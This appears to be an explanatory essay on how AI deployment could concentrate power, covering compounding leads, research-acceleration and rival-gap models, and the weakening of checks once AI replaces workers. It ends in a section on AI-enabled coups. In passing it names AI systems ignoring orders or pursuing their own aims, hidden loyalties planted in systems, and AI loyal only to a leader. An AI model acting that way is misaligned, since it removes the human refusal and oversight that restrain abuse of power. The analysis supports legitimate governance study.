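# How AI deployment can concentrate power: reinforcing advantages, weakened checks and lost resilience

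## What concentrated power is and how it can reinforce itself

AI-driven power concentration is a process in which a few people, companies or governments use artificial intelligence to gain so much control over money, force, information or public decisions that others can no longer restrain them. It is a concern of AI governance, the field that deals with the rules and institutions around AI. Two better-known concerns are that AI systems might act against their makers' wishes and that criminals or terrorists might misuse them. Power concentration can happen even when AI works exactly as its operators intend, so the risk depends on who the operators are and whether anyone can stop them.

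The claim that AI deployment can concentrate power has three parts. First, an early advantage in AI compounds, because whoever has it can use it to gain more. Second, checks on the powerful weaken as AI takes over work they once needed other people to do. Third, AI use that benefits each user can collectively make society less resilient. One part can be true without the others. For example, a lead might fade within a year while automation continues to weaken workers' bargaining position everywhere, with no single winner.

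### Power and its sources

Power is the capacity to get the outcomes one wants, including by controlling resources, decisions or what others can do. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) uses a similar definition from the sociologist Max Weber, who described power as the probability that someone can carry out their will despite resistance. The word "probability" is useful because power comes in degrees, and a person can hold a great deal of it without using it.

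A farmer who buys a tractor gains the power to plough more land, and the neighbours lose nothing. A landlord who can evict the farmer has power over the farmer. The sociologist G. William Domhoff, on the website Who Rules America, draws a related distinction between collective power, which people have by cooperating, and distributive power, which some people have over others. Much of what AI offers is at first power to do things, such as write software, design a drug or read a million documents. If every firm in a trade gets the same model, they can all do more and none gains on the others. If only one firm gets it, that firm can use the same ability to drive the others out. In war the two kinds of power are hard to tell apart, because armies mostly use their abilities against other people.

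In *The sources of social power*, the sociologist Michael Mann traces power to four sources. Ideological power rests on people's need for meaning and belongs to those who organise knowledge and belief, such as churches or broadcasters. Economic power comes from organising how people extract, make, distribute and consume what they live on. Military power is the mobilisation of violence, which the University of Sussex's notes on Mann, *Sources of power*, call "the bluntest form of power". Political power is a state's capacity to regulate life across a territory from a centre.

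People who hold one kind of power can turn it into another. Domhoff, on Who Rules America, compares power to energy in physics, which takes many forms, none of them primary, and can change from one to another. For example, a company that has grown rich by selling software might fund a candidate who, once elected, pushes through a licensing law that smaller rivals cannot afford to comply with. The company has turned money into political influence, and then influence into more money. But a lot of one kind of power often yields only a little of another. The head of an intelligence service may be able to frighten ministers and still have no lawful way to become a billionaire. This difficulty has probably done a good deal to keep power in many hands, and part of the question about AI is whether it makes conversion easier.

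### Market concentration and extreme concentration

Markets often become concentrated. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83 per cent of the AI chip market, by value, in the first quarter of 2026. A firm in that position can charge more than it could with stronger rivals, but it cannot jail a critic or cancel an election. Competition authorities can take it to court, and its customers can look for alternatives. Amazon (2026), for example, reported that its own processors, including an AI chip called Trainium, were bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $10 billion a year and growing at a triple-digit percentage.

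Extreme power concentration is a state in which a very small group makes the important decisions and almost everyone else has no effective say. Stead and Hobbs set three conditions for it. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, that actor or group must use the power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the disempowerment must become entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

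A laboratory or country may gain power gradually, by building up a lead in AI, or suddenly, if AI systems begin to improve AI systems. Someone may also take over other people's systems by hacking them, planting a hidden loyalty in them or seizing them by decree. Gaining power does not require having the best model. A government with a large secret police might gain more power over people from a middling model than a company without police would from a better one.

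The kinds of disempowerment Stead and Hobbs list are similar to Mann's four sources of power. People may lose political influence through a coup or mass surveillance, and economic influence through lost wages or dependence on one supplier. Automated enforcement may coerce them. Stead and Hobbs also describe epistemic disempowerment, which is control over what people are able to know, for example through censorship or slanted AI advice.

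Entrenchment is the use of power to make one's position hard to reverse. A head of state might replace the generals and officials who could have removed him with AI systems loyal to him. A country's lead in AI might grow so large that no foreign rival could challenge it. Many regimes have ended when their ruler died. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, raises the possibility that a government run by AI systems could preserve a dictator's values after his death.

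Each condition excludes some cases. A company that invents a cheap cure for malaria gains power but disempowers hardly anyone. A junta that seizes a country and loses it four years later has disempowered many people but has not entrenched itself. Stead and Hobbs are concerned with global disempowerment, so even total control of the largest country would not qualify by itself, because no country contains a majority of the world's people. 80,000 Hours similarly treats the seizure of one government as a possible step towards global disempowerment, since no single institution today makes all the important decisions. The definition does not quantify "severely" or "meaningfully", so two careful people could disagree about whether a given regime qualifies.

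Some concentration might lower other risks. A sole AI developer would have no competitor pushing it to cut back on safety, and fewer people would have access to tools for making biological weapons. 80,000 Hours acknowledges this but argues that regulation and international agreements could reduce the same dangers without a dictator. It adds that competing to become the sole developer could make everyone more reckless.

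### Loops and loop gain

A reinforcing loop is a cycle in which an advantage leads to more of the same advantage. For example, an AI company with the best model attracts customers, spends their money on compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI models), and trains a better model. A balancing loop is a cycle in which an advantage prompts a response that reduces it. For example, a chipmaker that charges high prices gives its customers a reason to design their own chips.

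Whether a lead grows or fades depends on the loop gain, which is how much further advantage each unit of advantage yields after one round of the loop. Suppose an advantage of 10 units returns half of itself each round, a gain of 0.5. Successive rounds yield 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, and the total approaches 20. For any gain *g* between 0 and 1, a starting advantage *A* adds up to *A*/(1 − *g*). If the gain is instead 1.1, the rounds yield 10, 11, 12.1 and so on, reaching about 26 in the tenth round after the first, and they keep growing.

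| Loop gain | Yield in the tenth round after the first | Total by then | Total in the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 3.5 | 69 | 100 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 110 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 26 | 185 | no limit |

A gain below 1 can still do harm. At 0.9, the starting advantage grows to ten times its original size before the growth runs out. A gain of 0.9 is also hard to tell from 1.1 early on. After one round, a starting advantage of 10 yields 9 or 11, and any real measure of advantage is noisy enough to hide the difference.

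Most loops have several links, and the gain of the whole loop is the product of the gains of its links. In an invented example, a unit of wealth buys 0.5 units of political influence, and a unit of influence brings in 1.5 units of wealth. The loop's gain is 0.75, so its effect shrinks with each round. If AI-run lobbying raises the first figure to 0.8, that change alone lifts the gain to 1.2, and the effect grows with each round. 80,000 Hours worries most about this kind of combination. Wealth makes it easier to gain political influence and prepare a seizure of power, control of a government makes it easier to amass wealth and steer information, and a public that cannot see what is going on is badly placed to resist either. A rule that weakens one link, such as a cap on campaign spending, can bring the gain of the whole loop below 1.

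The gain can also change over time. If it begins at 1.1 and drops by 0.05 each round as rivals copy the leader and regulators respond, the yields run 10, 11, 11.6, 11.6, 11.0, 9.9, 8.4. Each round soon adds less than the one before, and the total levels off at about 94. A gain above 1 today therefore does not prove that a lead will grow without limit. Growth models of AI similarly allow for research getting harder as it proceeds. 80,000 Hours names several forces that could limit the gain. The benefits of automating AI research may turn out to be weak, competition may put ever better models in ordinary people's hands, and most of today's powerful people have a motive to resist because they stand to lose if one small group pulls ahead. Leaders entrench themselves by weakening these balancing loops, for example by buying a rival or postponing an election, which keeps the gain high.

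The length of a round matters as much as the gain. With a gain of 1.1 and one round a year, a yield of 10 grows to 14.6 between elections held four years apart. With one round a month, it grows to about 970. A check that operates on a fixed schedule may work against the slower loop but be useless against the faster one, and 80,000 Hours raises this concern about elections if AI progress becomes very fast.

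### Checks and resilience

A check is anything that can stop or reverse a use of power. Formal checks, such as courts, legislatures and elections, are backed by law. Informal checks are actions people can take without formal authority, as when staff refuse an order or workers strike. Formal checks depend on informal ones more than is apparent from a constitution. A judge can order a prisoner's release, but a guard has to unlock the cell, so a machine that could do the guard's job might weaken the judge's power as well as the guard's.

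Formal checks on power have been weakening with little contribution from AI. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) draws on country experts' ratings for the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which scores the world's political systems every year. Between 2015 and 2025, legislatures' constraints on the executive weakened substantially in 21 countries and grew stronger in four. In the United States, the score for these constraints fell by a third in 2025 alone, which Nord and colleagues attribute to a rapid concentration of powers in the presidency. The electoral side of American democracy held steady over the same year, so different kinds of checks can evidently fail at different times.

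Resilience is the ability of a system to absorb a shock, keep its essential functions and recover. A town with several bakeries still has bread when one of them burns down. If all of them buy flour from the same mill, a fire at the mill leaves the town without bread, however well each bakery is run. This is a correlated failure, in which many users fail at the same time because they depend on the same thing. Hospitals that all came to rely on one AI system would be exposed to this risk. Lost resilience can also reinforce concentrated power. Stead and Hobbs list technological dependency as one of the routes to entrenchment. A provider that threatens to withdraw a service has much more leverage over people who have no alternative.

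### How widely power is spread today

The world in 2026 is still far from extreme concentration. The International Monetary Fund's October forecasts, charted in Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), put this year's output at $32.64 trillion for the United States, about 25.5 per cent of the world's total, and $21.55 trillion for China, about 17 per cent. These figures use market exchange rates. Voronoi's *Charted* (2026), which compares economies across two centuries, adjusts for price differences and gives China the largest share in 2025. In that series, the American share peaked at 29.7 per cent during the Second World War, and the British Empire had nearly a quarter at its nineteenth-century height.

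Companies are far smaller. Amazon, now the world's largest by revenue (Fortune, 2026), had net sales of $716.9 billion in 2025, equal to roughly 0.6 per cent of world output. This comparison overstates Amazon's size, because revenue includes the full price of goods that Amazon bought from others, whereas a country's output includes only the value added. Shares of output are also only a rough guide to power, since a firm with modest sales can matter enormously if nobody else makes what it makes.

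Political power has been moving into fewer hands. Nord and colleagues find that at the end of 2025, 1.6 billion people, or 19 per cent of the world, lived in electoral democracies, which hold free, fair and recurring elections whose winners actually govern. Another 0.6 billion, or 7 per cent, lived in liberal democracies, which also have effective limits on the executive and a strong rule of law. The remaining 74 per cent lived in autocracies. Twenty years earlier, the split between democracies and autocracies was even. The United States, with 343 million people, accounts for much of the latest movement between the two democratic groups because it dropped from liberal to electoral democracy in 2025. Some countries are hard to classify, so although the best estimate is 87 democracies, the number could be anywhere from 74 to 95. It seems clear that the decline began before today's AI, since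 the level of democracy that the average person lives under peaked in 2003.

### Evidence for a state of affairs that has not occurred

Nobody can directly observe extreme concentration of power through AI, so arguments for or against it have to draw on several kinds of evidence. Theory can show what follows from a set of assumptions and identify the quantity a dispute depends on, such as whether a loop gain is above or below 1, but it does not supply the number. History offers examples of how rulers behaved when they could do without their people's taxes or soldiers, although none of them had machines that could replace the civil service too. In experiments, researchers can vary one thing at a time, such as the order given to a person or an AI model, and count the refusals. But the stakes in a laboratory are usually low, and people who refuse an order there may not refuse one from a president.

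Field data on market shares, disputes and outages show what happens when real money and consequences are at stake. But they describe AI systems already in use, which may be much weaker than the ones the claim is about, and a few years of data may not be enough to tell whether a feedback loop is weakening or growing. Forecasts are the only way to put a probability on the whole chain of events, but they rest on judgement that can't be checked against past cases of extreme concentration through AI, because there are none.

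## Theory: when an early AI advantage grows and when it fades

An early lead in AI grows when it helps the leader progress faster than its rivals, and fades when rivals can catch up more cheaply than the leader can pull away. Four reinforcing loops could turn a small lead into a large one. Better AI can speed up AI research. Revenue can buy compute for better models, which bring in more revenue. Use can yield data that improves a model and attracts more users. Wealth can buy political influence that protects that wealth. Each loop has a step that looks weaker than the rest, and much of the theoretical dispute is about how weak that step is.

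### AI that speeds up AI research

Suppose a laboratory finds an algorithm that reaches the same performance with less computation. It can now train a more capable model on the chips it already owns. The laboratory uses that model to write code and run experiments, which helps it find the next better algorithm sooner.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe each link of this loop by its elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when one input rises by 1 per cent and the others stay fixed. Elasticities, like gains, multiply along the loop. There is also a shorter loop, because known algorithms affect how hard it is to find new ones, even without help from AI. Adding the two loops gives the total elasticity. In an invented example, the shorter loop contributes 0.3, a 1 per cent better algorithm makes models 0.7 per cent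 more capable, and a 1 per cent more capable model makes research 0.8 per cent faster. The total is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86. If AI becomes more useful in research and the 0.8 rises to 1.2, the total becomes 1.14.

Below 1, the growth rate falls as algorithms improve, unless someone adds researchers or chips. At exactly 1, it stays constant. Above 1, it rises even without more researchers or chips, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. This condition is harder to meet than a loop gain above 1, which only requires an advantage to keep growing.

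In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the elasticity has been well below 1, so steady progress has needed ever more research effort. For AI, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability into one scale, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. They estimate that each point has raised it by roughly 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, and this figure has been rising. They consider both estimates very uncertain.

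The weakest link is probably the one from a capable model back to better algorithms. A model can propose a thousand ideas overnight, but the laboratory still needs chips to test them, and perhaps people with the judgement to pick the promising ones. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a mathematical model of the same loop, in which growth is also limited by falling research productivity as capability advances and by the delay before an improvement speeds up research. If each cycle includes a training run of several months, progress will be slow even when the feedback is strong.

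### The gap between two rivals

A faster loop does not by itself mean a bigger lead, because rivals may have the same loop. The following model of two actors is an illustration with invented numbers. Each actor's capability *A* grows according to

dA/dt = gA^b

where dA/dt is the growth in capability per unit of time, *g* sets the pace, and *b* is the total elasticity. Dividing by *A* gives the growth rate, gA^(b − 1). If *b* is above 1, the actor with the larger *A* has the higher growth rate, so the ratio between the two widens. If *b* is 1, both grow at rate *g* and the ratio holds. If *b* is below 1, the leader has the lower growth rate and the ratio shrinks.

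With b = 2 and g = 0.5, an actor that starts at A₀ reaches A₀/(1 − gA₀t) at time *t*. If the leader starts at 2 and the follower at 1, then at t = 0.5 they are at 4 and 1.33, a ratio of 3. At t = 0.9 they are at 20 and 1.82, a ratio of 11. The formula puts the leader at infinity at t = 1, so it must stop describing a real actor before then.

| b | Ratio at the start | Ratio at t = 0.5 | Ratio at t = 0.9 | Follower's delay |
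| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.87 | 1.79 | 1.66 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 11 | 1.00 |

The last column gives the time the follower needs to reach the leader's starting level. In this model that delay never changes, because the follower takes the same path later. With b = 2, the follower stays one unit of time behind while the ratio goes from 2 to 11. A company six months behind might therefore stay six months behind throughout an acceleration, but the leader could do far more with those six months. To make the lead permanent, the leader would have to use it before the follower reached the same point.

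Followers can also copy. In a second illustration, the leader's capability *L* grows at a steady rate g₁. The follower's capability *F* grows at its own rate g₂, and the follower also closes a fraction *s* of the gap per unit of time:

dL/dt = g₁L

dF/dt = g₂F + s(L − F)

The ratio R = L/F then grows at the rate (g₁ − g₂) − s(R − 1), and it settles where that expression is zero, at 1 + (g₁ − g₂)/s. With growth rates of 1.0 and 0.8 and s = 0.4, the ratio settles at 1.5. It falls to 1.5 if the leader starts three times as capable as the follower and rises to 1.5 if the leader starts barely ahead, so the size of the early lead makes no difference in the long run. Slower copying raises the long-run ratio. If secrecy cuts s to 0.1, the ratio settles at 3, and if copying stops altogether, it grows without limit.

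Copying at a fixed rate eventually stops narrowing the relative lead of an actor whose growth is accelerating. If both actors follow the first model with b = 2, and the follower also copies at rate *s*, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's shrinks only while the follower's capability is below s/g. With g = 0.5 and s = 1.5, that threshold is 3, and above it the ratio grows again. This result would change if copying accelerated too, which it might, since an AI that can do research can also help work out how a rival's product was made.

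Copying may affect how hard companies race as well as who wins. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models laboratories that compete for commercial leadership but share the risk of a catastrophe. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would choose together. In the paper's calibrated example, three racing laboratories pass through rapid takeoff in 18 months, but a common rule on research shares would lengthen that to 69 months.

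### Revenue that buys compute

Costs largely determine whether the loop between revenue and compute leads to one company or to many. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) analyses the costs of foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many uses. Training is a large fixed cost, adapting the model to a particular use is a smaller one, and answering each request costs little. This produces economies of scale. A company that spends $1 billion on training needs $100 from each of 10 million customers to recover it, but only $10 from each of 100 million. Foundation models also have economies of scope, because the same model can check computer code, plan a holiday and give health advice, which spreads the training cost across several industries.

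Spending on compute for frontier models had roughly tripled every year for about 15 years when Korinek and Vipra wrote. If training costs grow faster than the revenue left after serving customers, the market can support fewer companies. In a hypothetical market where that revenue totals $10 billion a year and training a competitive model costs $1 billion a year, there is room for ten companies. If the training cost triples every year while the revenue doubles, there is room for four companies after two years and two after three. If both triple, there is still room for ten. Korinek and Vipra leave open whether training costs or revenue will grow faster.

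The weakest step in this loop is turning a better model into profit. In late 2024 the leading models were close substitutes, and prices barely covered the cost of running them. In what economists call Bertrand competition, companies with near-identical products undercut one another until the price falls to the cost of serving one more customer, which leaves nothing to pay for training. Investors can cover the loss for a while if they expect profits later. Princeton University (2025), in its notes on a talk by Korinek, gives an extrapolation of training costs to $10 billion per model in 2026 and $1 trillion by 2030. According to the notes, the returns may no longer justify the investment if larger models begin to disappoint. No industry can grow faster than the whole economy forever, although Korinek and Vipra point out that AI might make the economy itself grow faster.

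A price war can end in a concentrated market. Korinek and Vipra compare AI with the digital platforms of the early 2000s, where many companies lost money for years until most gave up and the survivors began to charge monopoly prices. Investors accepted the losses because each hoped to back a survivor. Low AI prices today could likewise be followed by high concentration, especially if the companies that drop out are those without another profitable business to pay their compute bills.

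### Use that yields data and customers

R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* describes a loop also seen in search engines and social networks. The more a company knows about its users, the better it can serve them, which attracts more users and more data. In AI, this loop depends mostly on data, because one person gains little when someone else joins ChatGPT, whereas a social network is useless without other members.

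The link from user data to model quality is the weak one. Korinek and Vipra note that user data is not the main source of improvement in foundation models. They also summarise work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that learning from data can favour the company that is behind if the value of extra data falls quickly enough. For example, if quality rises by one point with every tenfold increase in data, a leader with 100 million conversations is one point ahead of a follower with 10 million. If each collects another 10 million, the leader's model improves by 0.04 points and the follower's by 0.30. The leader would need ten times as many new conversations as the follower to keep its one-point lead.

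Customers may stay with the leader anyway. R Street Institute reports that businesses building on large models complain of high switching costs. Keeping customers this way slows the decline of a lead but doesn't improve the model. It strengthens the loop only if the company invests the money it earns from them, and the loop then runs through revenue and compute.

Data that outsiders cannot get may be a more lasting advantage than ordinary user data. Google, Meta and xAI can train on what people post on their platforms, while many publishers now block the crawlers that collect text for training. By 2024, 79 per cent of American news sites blocked OpenAI's crawler. Newcomers therefore cannot collect some of the text that earlier companies could. They can use synthetic data, which models generate for training, but generating it takes compute. Korinek and Vipra suggest shared public datasets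 and, in some cases, compulsory data sharing, although privacy laws often forbid companies from sharing personal data.

### Wealth that buys political influence

Zingales (2017), in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, calls the loop between money and politics the "Medici vicious circle", after the family that ruled Florence. A company with market power has more ability and more reason to influence politics than a company with many equal competitors.

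A dominant company can be politically influential on a modest lobbying budget, because officials who expect to look for work in a few years may treat a future employer kindly if it seems likely to survive. At the height of the 2008 financial crisis, according to Zingales, a hint of a job at Citigroup held little appeal because the bank might not last, whereas JP Morgan Chase looked secure. A dominant company seeks influence because it fears losing what it has. Its unusual profits give politicians or rivals something to take, and taking it is easier when the company owes its position to arriving first than when it owes it to skill, because less is lost in the transfer. If that is right, an AI company whose lead lies mainly in its data centres has more reason to seek political protection than one whose lead lies in what its researchers know.

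The English East India Company shows how long the loop can last. In 1600 the Crown gave it a 15-year trading monopoly, and it kept at least part of that monopoly until 1833. When Parliament chartered a competitor, some of the company's shareholders bought enough of the new firm to force a merger. The company then lent the Treasury £3.2 million, and the government renewed its monopoly.

Changing the law may not be enough to stop such a loop. Acemoglu and Robinson (2008), in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, distinguish the power that political institutions assign to people from the power they acquire in practice, for example by lobbying or bribery. In their model, a reform that takes formal power from an elite gives it a reason to invest in acquiring power in these other ways, which can partly or fully cancel the reform. One possible result is a "captured democracy", where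 democratic government survives but economic institutions still favour the elite. For example, a parliament might pass a tax on AI profits, but the tax authority might never have enough staff to collect it.

The link from money to influence is the weakest, because it depends on officials, judges, journalists and voters who can refuse to cooperate. Zingales stresses independent courts and media, limits on campaign funding, and public attitudes towards business. The United States weakened the link in 1907, when Congress banned companies from giving money directly to candidates for federal office. It made antitrust cases easier to bring in 1914, and broke up banks and corporate pyramids in the 1930s. By Zingales's account, these four decades of reform restored the balance. If the research and revenue loops complete a cycle within months, reform that takes that long may come far too late.

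Governments can also take de facto control of corporations, a possibility that AIER, an American free-market research institute, says Zingales overlooks. A government that did this to a leading AI company would break the company's own reinforcing loop. But the advantage would pass to people who already control the police and the army, so power could end up more concentrated than before.

### Larger pools of capital

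Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) make a different argument in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*. They predict that AI will favour large fortunes in general, including those of people who own no AI company. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero. People who produce it have still earned a living, partly because the law restricts copying and partly because most information is hard to use. For example, an engineer who could understand an obscure paper on battery chemistry had an advantage over people who could not.

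AI removes much of that advantage. If ten thousand companies can have an AI read the same paper on the day it appears, the advantage goes to those that can afford to build the battery factory. It has long been unclear whether large pools of capital earn higher returns than small ones, and small hedge funds have sometimes beaten big ones. Vincent and colleagues argue that with AI, large pools will earn higher returns. Investors would then do best to merge their money and let a few people or AI systems make the decisions. Vincent and colleagues call the extreme case a "capital singularity", in which very few actors, or only one, hold financial, informational and market power.

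In the two-actor model, equal returns at every size correspond to *b* = 1, and returns that rise with size correspond to *b* above 1. If a $100 billion fund earns 8 per cent a year and a $10 billion fund earns 5 per cent, the larger fund grows from ten times the size of the smaller one to nearly eighteen times in twenty years. If both earned the same rate, the ratio would stay at ten.

The argument assumes not only that capital becomes important, but also that each extra dollar is worth more to someone who already has many. Vincent and colleagues offer reasoning for the second assumption but no measurements. If a factory costs $5 billion, a $500 billion fund has no obvious edge over a $50 billion fund, and competition among several large funds would drive returns down. AI might also make it easier for lenders to judge a small company's plans, which would help people with good ideas and no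 money. The argument is more convincing where the smallest worthwhile project is enormous, as in frontier AI and chip manufacturing.

Even so, the argument shows why copying may not fully even out an early advantage. Publishing a model closes a gap in knowledge but may leave the gap in money untouched, and the richest users may gain the most from what becomes public. Vincent and colleagues therefore want journalists, researchers and other producers of information to pool their rights and bargain jointly with AI companies, though they acknowledge that such groups could become cartels.

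### Whether a research lead could become decisive

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the belief in a decisive lead the "dominance doctrine". In its usual form, the doctrine holds that AI systems will take over most AI research. The pace of progress would then depend on how good one's own AI already is, so any gap could only widen. The leader would use its advantage to build superior weapons, then use them, or threaten to, to make rivals shut down their own AI programmes. Anthropic once told prospective investors that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has written that a lead of only months could be decisive.

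Limited compute is the most direct obstacle. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which people spend 70 thinking and writing code and 30 waiting for experiments. If AI does the thinking and coding ten times as fast, the project takes 37 days. It can't take less than 30, however fast the AI works, because the experiments still take as long. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) take this obstacle seriously, as well as the months it takes to train a new model from scratch, but they think laboratories could get round both. They point out that better algorithms have historically also made experiments and training runs more efficient. If algorithms in the example become twice as efficient, the wait drops to 15 days and the whole project takes 22.

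That reply works if a laboratory uses the savings to finish sooner. But laboratories have often chosen to train larger models instead, and they may have to, because an idea that helps a small model may fail in a large one. Cunningham and colleagues observe that progress in algorithms has historically depended on growing compute. Those who expect a decisive lead answer that AI will also design better chips and speed up their production. Even if it does, factories and power stations take much longer to build than software, and the delay gives rivals time. Scarce compute could also concentrate power in other hands. Akimitsu (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that whoever controls an irreplaceable input has leverage over everyone who needs it.

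Diminishing returns are a separate problem, because an automated laboratory could work ten times as hard and still slow down if each discovery makes the next one harder. The paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that once AI's share of research effort is large, total effort could grow fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total cognitive work of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as that of people. However, much of the growth in AI work comes from buying more chips, so it does not show that the research loop could sustain itself without them.

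*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* addresses that narrower question by simulating fully automated AI research with a fixed amount of compute. The answer depends heavily on how much research speeds up at first and how quickly returns diminish. The paper concludes that there would be a significant extra acceleration at about the time AI surpasses the best people in many areas of science and engineering, which puts it between the sceptics and the believers. By the paper's own account, guesswork and subjective judgement strongly influence the results.

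Even a short acceleration could have long-lasting effects. In the first illustration, the ratio rises from 2 to 11 in 0.9 units of time when *b* = 2. If *b* then drops to 0.5 while *g* stays the same, the ratio takes about 25 units to return to 2. So rivals might not catch up soon even if returns must eventually diminish.

Copying might bring the ratio down faster. Companies can study published research, build on open-weight models and train their own systems on the outputs of a leader's model. Korinek and Vipra report that by late 2024 sixteen laboratories had surpassed the original GPT-4, which had been well ahead of its rivals a year earlier. But by then laboratories had stopped publishing much of what they found. A leader can also keep its best model for its own researchers, so that outsiders can't study it. It then loses revenue, which makes it harder to pay for compute. A company with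 patient investors could go without that revenue for a while, and a government that funded the research through taxes could do so for longer.

Staff who change jobs carry knowledge between companies, even when the companies publish nothing. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and xAI had a model among the top three within 17 months of its founding. According to Korinek and Vipra, newcomers often have to hire from the leaders and pay a premium, since researchers prefer to work where there is plenty of compute and other good researchers. Hiring from other companies can also strengthen a large company. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI, including its founders, and paid $650 million for licences as part of the deal. Over time, automation would make staff moves help newcomers less, because a researcher who leaves can take ideas along but not the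 thousands of AI systems that were carrying them out.

Price competition limits a leader only as long as the leader needs customers. A company that depends on sales has to price its models close to its rivals', which spreads the benefits and leaves little money for pulling ahead. If its AI became good enough to earn money directly, by designing drugs or trading shares, the company could stop selling access and compete with its former customers. In August 2026 the market was still far from that point. By Akimitsu's count, use of frontier models was spread across a dozen providers.

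People who hold what Amadori and colleagues call the "replacement doctrine" reject the last step of the argument even if AI automates most work. They expect large economic effects, and some of them fear great concentration of wealth, but they do not expect weapons that would let one country defeat all others. Measuring the research lead cannot settle this disagreement, because a laboratory could be eleven times as capable as its nearest rival by some measure and still face a nuclear-armed state that it cannot safely attack.

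Several proposals aim to keep any lead from growing that far. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. Korinek and Vipra consider compulsory sharing of research results and giving outsiders quick access to the leading companies' best tools. In the imitation model, these measures raise *s*, which lowers the ratio at which the gap settles. They also make powerful systems more widely available, and Korinek and Vipra accept that governments may have to give up some competition for safety if such systems become dangerous enough.

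## Theory: why checks on power depend on people being needed

A lead in AI gives its holder power over other people only if the holder's decisions are carried out, which has so far taken large workforces. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and according to 80,000 Hours, running Amazon takes 1.5 million. Workers can object, and the prospect of their objections limits what a leader will try. AI that did their work could remove that limit.

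### The argument from cooperation

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, describe how the AI company Anthropic wants its models to behave. The document also explains why Anthropic worries about concentrated power. People who seized power illegitimately in the past needed soldiers, officials and citizens to go along with them, and AI could do the work instead. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

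1. Rulers and managers need many people to carry out their plans.
2. Those people can refuse, delay, leak, strike or stop paying. If enough of them do so, the plan fails, and leaders who expect this hold back.
3. AI that does the same work on command removes this leverage.
4. Courts, legislatures and elections rely on the same people to put their decisions into effect.
5. Formal checks therefore weaken when AI replaces those people, even if no law changes.

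*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how a government depends on its people for taxes, security and the application of the law. Governments rely largely on taxes from working people, most of whom pay without resisting. Soldiers and police come from the population, so if a government treats the population badly enough, its own forces may revolt or decline to stop a revolt by others. Individual officers can also refuse particular orders. Judges, clerks and inspectors use discretion when they apply a law, and courts need officials to carry out their orders, such as a prison guard to unlock a cell.

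Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told 80,000 Hours that labour is a valuable asset that nobody can seize. A ruler can freeze an engineer's bank account or jail the engineer, but neither gets a bridge built. Most people have no other asset of this kind.

The number of people involved matters especially for secrecy, because a single leak can expose a plan. Suppose that each person who knows about an illegal plan has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it, whatever the others do. The chance that nobody reports it is less than 1 per cent if 1,000 people know, but about 90 per cent if only 20 do. Refusing an order is harder than leaking it, since one soldier who refuses may go to prison without stopping the order, which usually takes many refusals.

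AI could also make it easier to buy cooperation. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) lists reasons why talent is hard to buy today. Rich people often cannot judge skill in a field they don't know, highly skilled people are rare, and many of them care more about their work than about pay. Hadshar adds that organisations become inefficient beyond a certain size and that new workers take decades to raise. With AI, anyone who can pay for the compute can run more copies of a capable worker. The loop between wealth and politics was weak because officials, judges and journalists could refuse to cooperate, so replacing some of them with AI would strengthen it.

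The risk to these checks depends on how far automation has to go before people lose their leverage. Partial automation may even increase the leverage of those who remain. If a tax office replaces 950 of its 1,000 employees with AI, the 50 who keep the systems running can stop all tax collection by walking out. But a government can find 50 loyal people more easily than 1,000, and it can afford to pay them very well.

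The AI must also be obedient, because a leader gains little by replacing officials with a system that ignores orders or pursues its own aims. 80,000 Hours notes that fear of such behaviour could make people who want power less willing to rely on AI. The argument therefore applies most strongly if AI becomes very capable and easy to control, which most AI companies are trying to achieve.

### When someone seeks power

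Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines the deliberate route. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as strategy, persuasion and public administration, and robots that could do physical work. Such AI was well beyond the systems available when the paper was published in April 2025. Coups have been very rare in mature democracies, where soldiers expect one another to uphold the constitution. The paper identifies three ways AI could change this.

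One is AI that is loyal to the head of an institution, meaning that it follows the head's instructions when instructions conflict. Human employees are loyal to the law and their colleagues as well as to their boss, and a leader could replace them with AI that always puts the leader first. Forethought expects public pressure against this, particularly in armies and governments. But leaders have real authority, so asking for obedient AI can sound reasonable, and in a war or emergency few people may have time to object. A president might want such a system just to get things done and only later notice that nobody is left to refuse an order.

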